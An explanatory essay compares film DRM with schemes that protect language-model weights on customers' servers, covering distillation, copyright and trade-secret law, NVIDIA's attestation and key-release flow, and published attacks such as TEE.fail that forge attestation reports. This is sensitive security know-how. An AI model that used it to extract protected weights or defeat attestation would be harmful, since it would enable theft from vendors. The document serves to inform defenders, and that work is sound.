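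The phone contains a secret device key and a decryption module, a small closed program that on most Android phones is Google's Widevine. According to *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023), the module creates an encrypted request, the app forwards it to the licence server, and the server returns a licence. In outline, the server checks the subscription and the device, encrypts the content key so that only this phone can recover it, and adds rules such as an expiry date. The module then recovers the content key, decrypts the segments one by one and passes them on for display.

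Widevine has three security levels. At L1, the highest, decryption and video processing take place inside a trusted execution environment, while at L3 they run in ordinary software. Many services send only low-resolution video to L3 devices, so a pirate who breaks one gets an inferior copy.

Decrypted video also needs protection on its way to the screen. On a well-protected phone, it goes into memory that apps cannot read. When a computer or set-top box uses an external screen, a system called HDCP checks the screen and encrypts the signal in the cable. Windows' Protected Media Path relies on encryption, integrity checks and obfuscated code, according to Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*.

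Studios also plan for attackers breaking a player's protection. PlayReady, Microsoft's rival to Widevine, can give different consumers different program files and keys. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that this makes one break less likely to affect everyone, and that a service can refuse new licences to a compromised client, which the industry calls revocation.

A service can also mark each subscriber's copy. In one common method, it prepares two slightly different versions of each segment, A and B, and sends every subscriber a different sequence of As and Bs. Twenty segments allow about a million (2²⁰) different sequences. If a copy turns up on a pirate site, the service reads the sequence and looks up the account. But people who obtain several differently marked copies can combine them and damage the mark, as *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle,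 England and colleagues, 2002) pointed out.

### What went wrong with DVDs and their successors

A player needs the content key to decrypt the film, and the player belongs to the customer. A stronger cipher does not change this. A pirate needs either the decrypted film, which takes up 4.5 GB for two hours at five megabits per second, or the content key, which is typically only 16 bytes.

The DVD industry's Content Scramble System, introduced around 1996, also had a weak cipher. Its 40-bit keys allowed about 1.1 trillion possibilities, which a computer trying a million per second could test in under 13 days, and flaws in the cipher made faster attacks possible. In October 1999, three people released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. By most accounts, they started from a key that the manufacturer of a software player had failed to hide. The system had no working way to revoke keys, and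 the studios could not change the encryption on the millions of discs and players already sold. Biddle and colleagues recall that the code spread over websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts.

The next system, AACS, which protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, had 128-bit keys and could revoke players. To see how revocation works, suppose there are only four players, A to D. Each holds three keys: one of its own, one shared within its pair (A and B, or C and D), and one shared by all four. Normally the studio encrypts a disc's main key once, with the key that all four share. If pirates publish player B's keys, the studio encrypts the main key of each new disc twice, once with the key that C and D share and once with A's own key. A, C and D can still play new discs, but B can't because it has neither key. AACS uses a more efficient scheme of the same kind for a very large number of players.

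Around the beginning of 2007, hobbyists found AACS keys in the memory of software players on PCs. One of these keys worked for every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc released until then. In April 2007 the licensing body demanded that websites remove it, and users responded by posting it more widely. The industry revoked the key for future discs and made owners update their software players, but somebody reported having the replacement key about a week before the first discs that used it went on sale. Even when revocation worked, the published keys still decrypted all the older discs.

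Streaming services can update their players over the internet, but the software versions of their DRM have had similar trouble. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* observes that closed decryption modules rely mostly on obscurity. It describes getting past the obfuscation of Widevine's L3 version on Android and recovering the secret from which its other keys derive.

Security Explorations reported in *Microsoft PlayReady security research* (2022) that a fake PlayReady device identity had given it access to every film in the on-demand library of the French broadcaster CANAL+, along with the keys. Adam Gowdiak, who runs the company, wrote in August 2024 that the CANAL+ licence server also accepted a Windows client, although the service was meant for set-top boxes. He argued that this makes revocation nearly irrelevant, because a pirate whose identity is revoked can switch to another of the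 hundreds of millions of Windows identities.

Gowdiak also attacked the Windows player. According to SecurityWeek, he showed that an attacker could obtain content keys and use them to download films from Netflix, Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime. The attack exploited weaknesses in the Protected Media Path and in Warbird, Microsoft's tool for hiding how code works. Gowdiak described the findings publicly in December 2024 but held back the working programs, so other researchers have had less chance to test his findings.

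AACS, Widevine and PlayReady all use modern ciphers, but the attackers in these cases didn't have to break them. They found keys in software running on their own machines or impersonated an approved player. Hardware-based levels such as Widevine L1 are harder to attack. But a service that also wants customers with ordinary PCs has to support weaker players, and can only limit the quality of the video it sends them.

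### One unprotected copy

Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft argued that breaks like these would defeat film protection even if they were rare. They used the name "the darknet" for the networks through which people share copies, including file-sharing services, copied discs and friends who swap passwords. They assumed that some users will always obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users. One expert who decrypts a film can then supply everybody else, however well other players are protected.

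Once someone decrypts a film, copies can spread to people who could not have decrypted it themselves. A response to *DarkNet* (2002) on the blog Freedom to Tinker calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". Biddle and colleagues use "break once, break everywhere" for a different problem, in which a method that works on one player also works on all the others, as DeCSS did for DVDs. Giving every player its own key helps with this second problem but does not stop decrypted copies from spreading.

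Biddle and colleagues concluded that stronger protection can reduce legal sales, because a customer can do more with an unprotected pirate copy than with a protected one from a shop. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost. Streaming services have largely done so, though they still use encryption.

The usual defence of DRM is that it only has to delay the first pirated copy. Suppose a film's sales halve every four weeks. Half of its total income then arrives in the first four weeks, so protection that lasts that long secures half the income even if it fails completely afterwards. Game publishers reason the same way when they pay for Denuvo. This works only if the protection holds for those weeks, which it does not if a pirate can get the content keys on the day a film appears on a streaming service.

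Biddle and colleagues also accepted that their conclusion depends on how fast copies travel. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies instantly reached everyone who wanted them, but a weak system would work well if people shared copies only within small, isolated groups of friends. Lawsuits had already closed Napster and other centralized services, and most users of the file-sharing network Gnutella downloaded files without sharing any. Films were also too large at the time for most home connections.

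### The same parts in a system for weights

A vendor can build a similar system for a local model, with a counterpart for each part of the film system.

| Film | Weights | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted segments on a web server | Encrypted weights file on the customer's disk | The player decrypts a few seconds at a time; the whole model stays decrypted while in use |
| Licence server | Key release after a check of the customer's machine | A machine without a network cannot repeat the check |
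| Device key | Secret key built into a processor or GPU | Little, if the chip keeps it secret |
| Decryption module and video decoder | Runtime, driver and GPU | Much more software handles the decrypted data |
| Protected video path | Encrypted link to the GPU and protected GPU memory | The weights never have to appear on a screen |
| Revocation of a player | Refusing keys for new models or renewals | Existing copies keep working, as with films |
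| Mark in each subscriber's copy | Mark in each customer's weights | A thief can alter weights by training them further |

Films have an advantage over model weights because the player needs each segment only once, in order, and can then erase it. At five megabits per second, the player decrypts about 0.6 MB per second. Ten seconds of film take up about 6 MB of a 4.5 GB file, so someone who copied the player's memory once would get a short clip. The bank's 140 GB model uses all its weights for every token. At 20 tokens per second, the GPUs read 2.8 TB per second, about 4.5 million times as much as the film player decrypts. The server therefore has to keep the whole model ready in GPU memory, and a single copy of that memory contains all the weights.

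The chips differ too. Most phones and PCs decode compressed video with a small circuit that does only this job and doesn't need to run customers' own programs. It follows a published standard that stays the same for years. The manufacturer can connect it directly to the decryption hardware and the display, so apps and even the operating system never have to handle a decrypted picture.

A GPU runs whatever programs its owner loads. Running a language model requires a driver, math libraries and a runtime, which developers keep changing to support new models and run them faster. Some of this software has to read the decrypted weights. To protect weights as well as a good phone protects video, the vendor has to place this software inside the protected area and control every update, or use a GPU that can isolate the whole calculation. A chip that could run only one fixed model would be easier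 to protect, but the customer would need a new chip for each new model.

Weights are easier to protect than films during use. A subscriber has to see the film, so even perfect hardware must show it on a screen, where a camera can record it. A model's users need only its answers. If the hardware works as intended, the weights can stay inside it for their whole useful life.

Streaming services send low-resolution video to players with weak copy protection. A model vendor could also deliver its best model only to machines with protected hardware and a smaller one to everyone else. The smaller model would be no harder to steal, but the thief would get a less capable model. Google does something similar in effect by putting Gemini Nano on users' disks and keeping its strongest models on its own servers.

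### A few customers instead of millions

The darknet argument is about works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and Biddle and colleagues explicitly left out industrial secrets. Gemini Nano fits that description, but a model that a vendor delivers to thirty banks does not. The vendor knows who its customers are, can refuse to sell to a company it doesn't trust, and can inspect the banks' machine rooms if the contract allows it. Biddle and colleagues also thought sales to corporations were less exposed, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks.

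A stolen model also has fewer potential users than a stolen film. One requirement for a sharing network, according to Biddle and colleagues, is that nearly everyone has a device that can use the copies. Every phone and television can show a film, but a large language model needs a server with several expensive GPUs. This obstacle is shrinking, though, since anyone can rent such a server by the hour.

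Having few customers does not protect a vendor from a single dishonest employee, as the Mistral leak showed. A model thief also may not want to share the weights. A film pirate who keeps the copy private costs the studio one ticket, but a competitor who secretly uses a stolen model in its own business could cost the vendor much of its income. Because the competitor would never upload the weights, the vendor might never find a copy to check for a mark.

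### A film lasts longer than a lead

People still pay to watch films from the 1970s, and no other film is quite a substitute for *The Godfather*. General-purpose language models lose their advantage much faster, because rivals release open-weight models that do about as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long this takes by looking up each open-weight model's score on one index of AI progress and the date on which a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

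On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows until a better open-weight model appears. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Among earlier flagship releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

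The argument for delay is therefore stronger for some weights than for films, because a free equivalent may make stolen weights worthless within weeks, and a studio cannot count on that for a stolen film. Suppose a vendor had delivered a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 to its customers on 1 September, and a thief had needed until 4 November to extract it. That day, the thief could instead have legally downloaded an open-weight model with the same score.

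This applies less well to specialised models. Raschka compared scores on a general index, but two models with equal scores can perform very differently on one bank's documents. The lead also varies by subject. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a vendor has trained a model on private medical or legal records that nobody else has, an open-weight rival may take years to match it, or may never match it. Raschka adds that AI companies may reach a given score privately before releasing a model, so someone who stole an unreleased model would gain a longer lead.

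A short lead also strengthens the threat of revocation, because a bank that loses the right to future models keeps a copy that falls behind within months. The threat would deter a customer who wants a good model every year more than one who wants a single model for a single purpose.

### Recording a screen and distilling a model

A subscriber can copy a film without its key by pointing a camera at the television, because the player has already decrypted the film. The recording loses sharpness, colour and probably the surround sound, and compressing it again removes more detail. Still, two hours of recording capture the whole story, which is all viewers need.

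Distillation uses a model's answers in the same way, to train a new model. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The teacher has to answer its honest users, and encrypting its weights does not change its answers.

A language model chooses each word from a list of probabilities, and a student learns more from the list than from the chosen word alone. Suppose that after the words "This agreement", the teacher gives "terminates" a probability of 0.7, "ends" 0.25 and "lapses" 0.05. A student at an early stage gives the same words 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training reduces a number that measures the mismatch,

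L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's. Here L is about 0.87. It would fall to 0.75, its minimum, if the student matched the teacher exactly. If the student saw only the word "terminates", it would learn that this was a good choice but not that "ends" was a reasonable alternative. Hosted services often withhold most of these probabilities. An administrator who controls the runtime on the bank's server can usually read them all.

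Unlike a recorded film, a set of a model's answers is never complete. A student model trained on them learns mainly about what somebody asked, and a small one may not be able to imitate everything in the answers. After an investigation, Reuters concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Chinese model with 72 billion weights.

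Unlike a camera recording, a student model can also surpass its teacher in some respects, because its makers can combine the best answers of several teachers and add their own training.

American agencies now treat this as a threat to national security. In a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which disguise where requests come from, and used software that switched to another route if one was blocked. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique,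 but object to the scale and targets of these campaigns and to the breach of the American companies' terms.

Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. The advisory calls it the core of their development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle the question, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results.

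The agencies say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when it came out. If the agencies are right, distillation has already shortened the lead that makes Anthropic's closed weights worth stealing, without anyone copying them.

The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual accounts and usage, to alter their answers slightly when they suspect distillation, and to share what they learn. These measures depend on the vendor seeing the questions, which it can't do when the model runs on a bank's disconnected server. A server that produces 1,000 tokens per second generates a billion in under twelve days, and the bank pays only for the electricity. The bank could therefore distil the model even if protected hardware hid the weights perfectly.

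### Does copyright cover weights?

Studios have had strong legal support, particularly in the United States. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work protected under this title", even if no illegal copying follows. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that other provisions forbid trading in circumvention tools.

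The studios used the ban on tools to sue a magazine that had put DeCSS on its website, and an American appeals court upheld an order against the magazine in 2001. In Norway, where different law applied, a court acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, one of the program's makers. The American ruling allowed the studios to keep legitimate companies from selling such programs, but DeCSS remained on the internet.

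Section 1201 bans bypassing access controls on "a work protected under this title." A film is clearly such a work, but model weights may not be, which is a problem for model vendors. If copyright doesn't cover weights, decrypting them may not violate section 1201, and copying them doesn't infringe copyright.

Most legal writers who have considered the question doubt that copyright covers weights. The law firm Sidley Austin, in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), considers it unlikely because a training process generates the numbers and American copyright requires a human author. It adds that, as of mid-2026, no American decision had squarely established copyright in weights. It doesn't expect patents to protect weights either, since bare numbers don't fall into any patentable category. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*,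 suggest that courts could see weights as purely functional, which would exclude them from copyright.

There are arguments on the other side. Compiled programs are also long strings of numbers that people cannot read, and copyright protects those. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, which deals with European law, adds that people control training at a high level, and that this might be enough to make them authors. A vendor could point to its choice of data, the examples its staff wrote and the many decisions its engineers made along the way. But the article finds the functional objection hard to overcome. Each weight has the value that makes the model work, and nobody could have expressed the same instruction differently. (A thief can rescale many weights without changing the answers, as described earlier, but this hardly makes the original values a creative choice.)

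A vendor might avoid the question by arguing that its encryption also guards something copyright clearly covers, such as the runtime. The printer maker Lexmark argued similarly when a supplier made chips that let other companies' toner cartridges work in its printers. In 2004 an appeals court rejected Lexmark's claim that its authentication check controlled access to the printer's own program, partly because anyone who bought a printer could read that program from its memory. A vendor that leaves decrypted weights readable in the customer's memory might meet the same objection. Sidley Austin also notes that section 1201 has exemptions, including for good-faith security research and for reverse engineering to make programs work together.

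In the European Union, a vendor may also be able to use a separate right that protects databases for 15 years if somebody has made a substantial investment in them. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that a weights file could qualify. The vendor could then enforce the right against anyone who extracts or reuses a substantial part of the file, even without a contract. However, the investment must go into obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, and the EU's highest court does not count money spent on creating them. The article responds that training organises information already present in the data. Even if a court agreed, only companies and individuals based in the EU could use the right, so it would help Mistral but not OpenAI.

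### Trade secrets and contracts

American vendors therefore rely mainly on secrecy and on agreements with their customers. Information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. It does not need an author, so weights can qualify. The law firm Sidley Austin lists encryption, tiered access and monitoring for extraction among suitable measures. Even encryption that a determined administrator can defeat may help in court, as evidence that the vendor tried to keep the weights secret. Google would have more trouble claiming that Gemini Nano is a secret, because it put the model unencrypted on so many people's disks.

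The owner of a trade secret cannot stop anyone from discovering it independently or by reverse engineering. A bank's administrator who copied the weights might claim to have only reverse-engineered them, on a machine the bank owned. To counter that defense, the vendor's contract should require the bank to keep the weights confidential and not extract them, because federal law treats breaching a duty of secrecy as an improper way to obtain a secret.

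Weights also lose trade secret protection once they are generally known. The vendor can still pursue the person who leaked them, but it has a much weaker case against a stranger who downloads them a year later. A film studio, by contrast, keeps its copyright however widely pirates have shared a film, and can still take action against the next website that offers it. For models, the single leaked copy in the darknet argument can therefore destroy the legal protection as well as the technical one.

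A contract is similarly limited because it binds the bank but not outsiders who obtain the weights from someone else. Likewise, Henderson and Lemley point out that a user can post a model's answers online, where a competitor who never accepted the terms can train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but Reuters reports that distillation itself is not illegal. The Leaflet cites a 2012 European ruling that allows a lawful user to observe, study and test a program to understand the ideas behind it. That ruling may make a ban on studying a model's behaviour harder to defend in Europe.

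Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. Courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something that copyright law lets people copy, and terms that restrict competition may violate antitrust law. They found that, as of December 2024, no AI company had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order.

Their doubts mainly concern standard terms that millions of users accept with a click. A bank, by contrast, negotiates its contract and has a reputation and assets to lose. The vendor can ask for inspections, records of who entered the server room, and a large fixed payment if the weights leak from the bank's premises. But to claim that payment, the vendor would have to prove which of its thirty customers the copy came from.

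## Running encrypted weights inside protected hardware

The administrator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory, which is how the bank's administrator could copy the weights in the earlier examples. A processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by encrypting the memory of a chosen virtual machine with a key that never leaves the chip. The administrator can still start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its memory. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs can work as part of such a virtual machine.

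A vendor can use these parts to deliver encrypted weights and release the key only to a virtual machine it has approved. NVIDIA publishes a reference design, last updated in June 2026, for doing this on customer-owned servers.

### From encrypted file to first answer

The vendor first builds an image containing the virtual machine's operating system, the runtime and any other software that will handle decrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says every program with access to the weights, the users' prompts or the intermediate results has to run inside this virtual machine. In the version NVIDIA tested, remote login is off, so the bank's administrator can't open a command line in the virtual machine.

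NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* then goes roughly as follows:

1. The vendor signs the image, encrypts the weights, and puts the decryption key on a key server together with a policy that sets the conditions for releasing it.
2. The bank's staff set up the server, switch its GPUs to confidential mode and start the vendor's image.
3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
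4. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The reports include the nonce and identify the chips, the firmware and the software.
5. The verifier compares the reports with approved values and with the policy.
6. The key server checks who is asking and whether the verifier accepted the reports, then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts answering requests.

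The reports identify software by its measurement, a hash of its contents. If the administrator modifies the runtime to save the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the verifier rejects the report. Replaying an old report fails because it contains an old nonce. The administrator also can't forge a report, because each chip signs with its own private key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the GPU's key is fixed in the chip at the factory and no software can read it.

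This fixes the weakness in the law firm's licence check. The administrator can't read the memory that holds the decrypted weights, and llama.cpp running outside the virtual machine can read only the encrypted file. The vendor also controls the runtime, so it can withhold the word probabilities that make distillation easier.

### The key server in the bank's building

NVIDIA's flow puts the key on a server on the customer's premises. That lets the bank restart its model when the internet is down, but it also puts the key to all 140 GB in the same building as the administrator. Whoever administers the key server could add a modified image to the list of approved ones and, with some products, might be able to export the key directly.

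NVIDIA therefore separates owning the equipment from controlling the key policy. Its *Reference Implementations*, which uses key-management software from Fortanix, requires each deployment to name who controls that policy. When the aim is to protect a model, the vendor controls the policy and the customer controls the infrastructure. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds a separate "key-release authority", which by default does not administer the servers or virtual machines. The same document says the customer should not have the model keys, so the bank's own staff should not act as this authority.

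The vendor could administer the key server remotely or pay a third party to do it. On a site with no network, the bank would have to let an outsider in whenever the server needed maintenance. Fortanix can also host the service. That seems safer for the vendor, and the bank would lose little by it. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, so a model that was already running would keep working if the hosted service failed.

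### What NVIDIA says the design stops

| Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|
| A host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory | A malicious image from the vendor |
| Someone copying unencrypted weights from the disk | Flawed inference code inside the virtual machine |
| Someone taking keys from the places where virtual machines usually store them | An application that records users' data |
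| Ordinary debugging and administration tools | A compromised administrator of attestation or key release |
| | Side channels |
| | Physical attacks |
| | The operator switching the machine off or blocking its network |

Some of the exclusions leave the bank exposed, since it has to trust that the vendor's image won't send customer records out, although it can restrict the image's network connections. Others matter more to the vendor. The bank's staff can send the model any request they like, so a flaw in the runtime that lets a crafted request take over the program could expose the weights. Attestation would not detect the attack, because the flawed runtime is the approved one.

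Physical attacks and side channels are the most serious exclusions for a vendor, because the bank owns the server and controls the room. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) set the more ambitious goal of preventing interposers, devices inserted into a connection to record its traffic, from revealing any information from the PCIe link or the processor's memory. It included "basic" physical attacks in its scope and excluded "sophisticated" ones. The 2026 document excludes physical attacks without making that distinction.

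### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

In confidential mode, the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange over the PCIe link, so the recordings used in Hermes would contain that data only as ciphertext. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, found that some information about the traffic remains visible, because the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not the data that organises the command queue.

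Jain and colleagues write that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory after they arrive. The GPU blocks unauthorised programs from reading that memory, but someone who could probe the memory hardware would find the weights. The researchers explain that encrypting the weights there would slow every read too much.

NVIDIA's documents suggest that most of its data-centre GPUs, though not all current ones, leave their memory unencrypted. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but the entries for the H100, H200 and B200 contain no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but only in passing. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) state explicitly that the memory of the larger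 GPUs stays unencrypted. They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs models on this hardware.

The difference probably comes from how the chips are built. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on a circuit board, where someone could attach a probe to the connections. The larger GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections without breaking a very expensive chip. Nobody seems to have publicly copied a model this way.

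The links between GPUs are easier to reach. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the bank's model needs at least two, and NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for that generation leaves the links between them unencrypted. The later Blackwell generation encrypts these links. VentureBeat reports that the newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every link among the 72 GPUs in a rack, but doesn't mention encrypting the data in GPU memory.

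### How much speed the protection costs

The measurements differ widely.

| Source | What ran | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, adapted runtime, B300 GPUs | 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Language models, adapted runtimes, B300 GPUs | As little as 1% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | Language models in vLLM, not adapted | 30% to over 100% more time per token |
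| Verma and Drean | Further training of two models | 18% to 32% lower throughput |
| Jain and colleagues, citing earlier work | Various | 10% to 20% more delay |

NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance reflects its better results. Only two of the 14 settings it lists lost 2% or less, and the average loss was about 4%. NVIDIA sells the hardware and Tinfoil sells services that run on it, so both benefit from reporting small losses, but Tinfoil also published the largest losses.

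Verma and Drean found that the GPU calculates at full speed and that nearly all the delay comes from communication. The GPU can't read the processor's protected memory directly, so the processor encrypts data into a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. On a B300, sending one command took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. With vLLM, the processor also tends to wait for a small result after every token. Adapted runtimes move that wait to a separate thread so the next token can start on time.

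Loading the weights also takes longer inside protected hardware. The normally faster route from processor to GPU dropped from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, so loading the bank's model would take 13 to 35 seconds instead of about 2.5. The normally slower route still carried 15 GB per second.

The vendor builds the software image, so it can choose a runtime adapted to the protected hardware, and speed need not be a serious obstacle. But the vendor can't fix a weakness in the processor.

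### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the newest protected processors from Intel and AMD. They built an interposer that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. The attacker must also control the operating system to place the data they want on the module being recorded.

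The researchers exploited the processors' deterministic memory encryption without breaking the cipher. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who knows what one block of ciphertext contains can recognize that content when the same ciphertext reappears at that address. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this problem for the PCIe link, where NVIDIA avoids it by mixing a value that changes with each message into the encryption.

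Intel's older protected memory for PCs did not have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 MB. Server processors protect up to 1 TB. Keeping a changing value for each block would take extra storage, and the processor would have to look up the value on every read. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update.

The researchers targeted the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. For each signature, the processor generates a new secret number k and processes it a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the signing program filled the table. When the program later used an entry, they recognised its ciphertext and learned the corresponding bits of k.

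A single k gives away the private key. In this type of signature (ECDSA), the signer calculates

s = (z + r·d) / k

where z comes from the message, r and s are published as the signature, and d is the private key. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number n. Rearranged, the formula is

d = (s·k − z) / r

In a toy example, n is 101, z is 10, r is 3 and s is 87. An observer who learns that k is 5 can multiply it by 87 to get 435, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 101. Subtracting 10 gives 21, and dividing by 3 gives the private key, 7. The numbers used in practice have about 77 digits, but the calculation is the same.

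The researchers recovered such a key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With it, they could sign false reports that any software was running under Intel's protection when it was on a computer without that protection. The GPU signs its own report with a key they did not have, so they presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications without any protection, including a front end for a language model.

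AMD's newest processors have a feature that prevents the host's software from seeing the encrypted memory of a protected virtual machine. The feature does not hide memory traffic from an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, and researchers used one to extract signing keys from a program inside such a virtual machine.

### From a forged report to a model's weights

Nobody has publicly used TEE.fail to steal a vendor's model. Besides the two GPU applications, the researchers attacked blockchain systems and obtained secrets that the hardware was supposed to hide. One can infer in only a few steps that a thief could obtain a model key the same way.

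In NVIDIA's flow, the key server relies on reports. Someone with a stolen Intel key could sign a false report that the vendor's approved image is running on an approved processor, include the fresh nonce, and attach a report from a real GPU. Unless the key server makes some further check, it would send the model key to an ordinary program. The bank already has the encrypted weights on its disk and needs only that key to decrypt them.

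A thief might not need a false report. In the attack on a blockchain called Secret, the researchers extracted an application's private key from protected memory without forging anything. A virtual machine may use a similar private key to decrypt the message containing the model key. Watching the weights pass through the processor's memory would be much less useful, because deterministic encryption mainly exposes values that repeat at the same address, and weights are loaded once.

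NVIDIA's design runs on the processors that this attack affects. NVIDIA lists Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research extends to both generations and to the newer Xeon 6. NVIDIA tested its design on AMD's EPYC 9555, from the Zen 5 generation that Chuang and colleagues attacked.

### Secure locations

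Intel says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The security specialist Bruce Schneier replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware is supposed to address.

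The manufacturers' position makes more sense for cloud servers. A cloud company guards its buildings, and its business would suffer badly if customers learned that its technicians were attaching interposers to the servers. The bank, however, guards the server itself and may also be the one trying to steal the weights.

Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that operators of protected systems have begun to adopt. One is to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud facility before sending it secrets. The other is to accept only processors on a list of individual units known to be in secure places. For the bank's server, a location check would at best confirm that the machine is in the bank.

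A list of processors would still help the vendor somewhat. A thief could no longer request the model with a key extracted from a second-hand server, and would have to open one of the listed machines instead. The vendor could seal those machines, inspect them and ask about unexplained shutdowns. If the vendor runs the machines itself, as AWS does in its AI Factories, it can also monitor them with cameras and decide who opens the racks.

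### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for setting the terms on which a key server releases weights. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key server, both sign it. The key server accepts only a manifest fixed in advance, so a customer can't submit a more lenient one.

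The standard also requires the protected virtual machine to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the virtual machine must stop serving the model and wipe its key. A vendor could use this to withdraw a model from a customer who has stopped paying, which a single check at start-up does not allow. But the virtual machine needs a reliable clock and a reachable key server.

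OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the key server and the protected program as one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration releases the key for an approved measurement and refuses it for a changed one. All 91 of the standard's tests pass, but they don't check the GPU's signatures and they use made-up certificates to check the processor's. The tests show that the rules work as written, but a vendor still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

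Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, acknowledges further limits in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved program can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so. The sample code can record that permission has lapsed, but this record doesn't prove that a real system has erased the key from its memory. The standard also can't detect TEE.fail, because a signature made with a stolen attestation key is valid.

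### HyperTheft and other side channels

TEE.fail recovers keys, but HyperTheft, published in 2024, recovers a protected model's weights from patterns in its encrypted memory. Both belong to a class of attacks that exploit information leaked through ciphertext.

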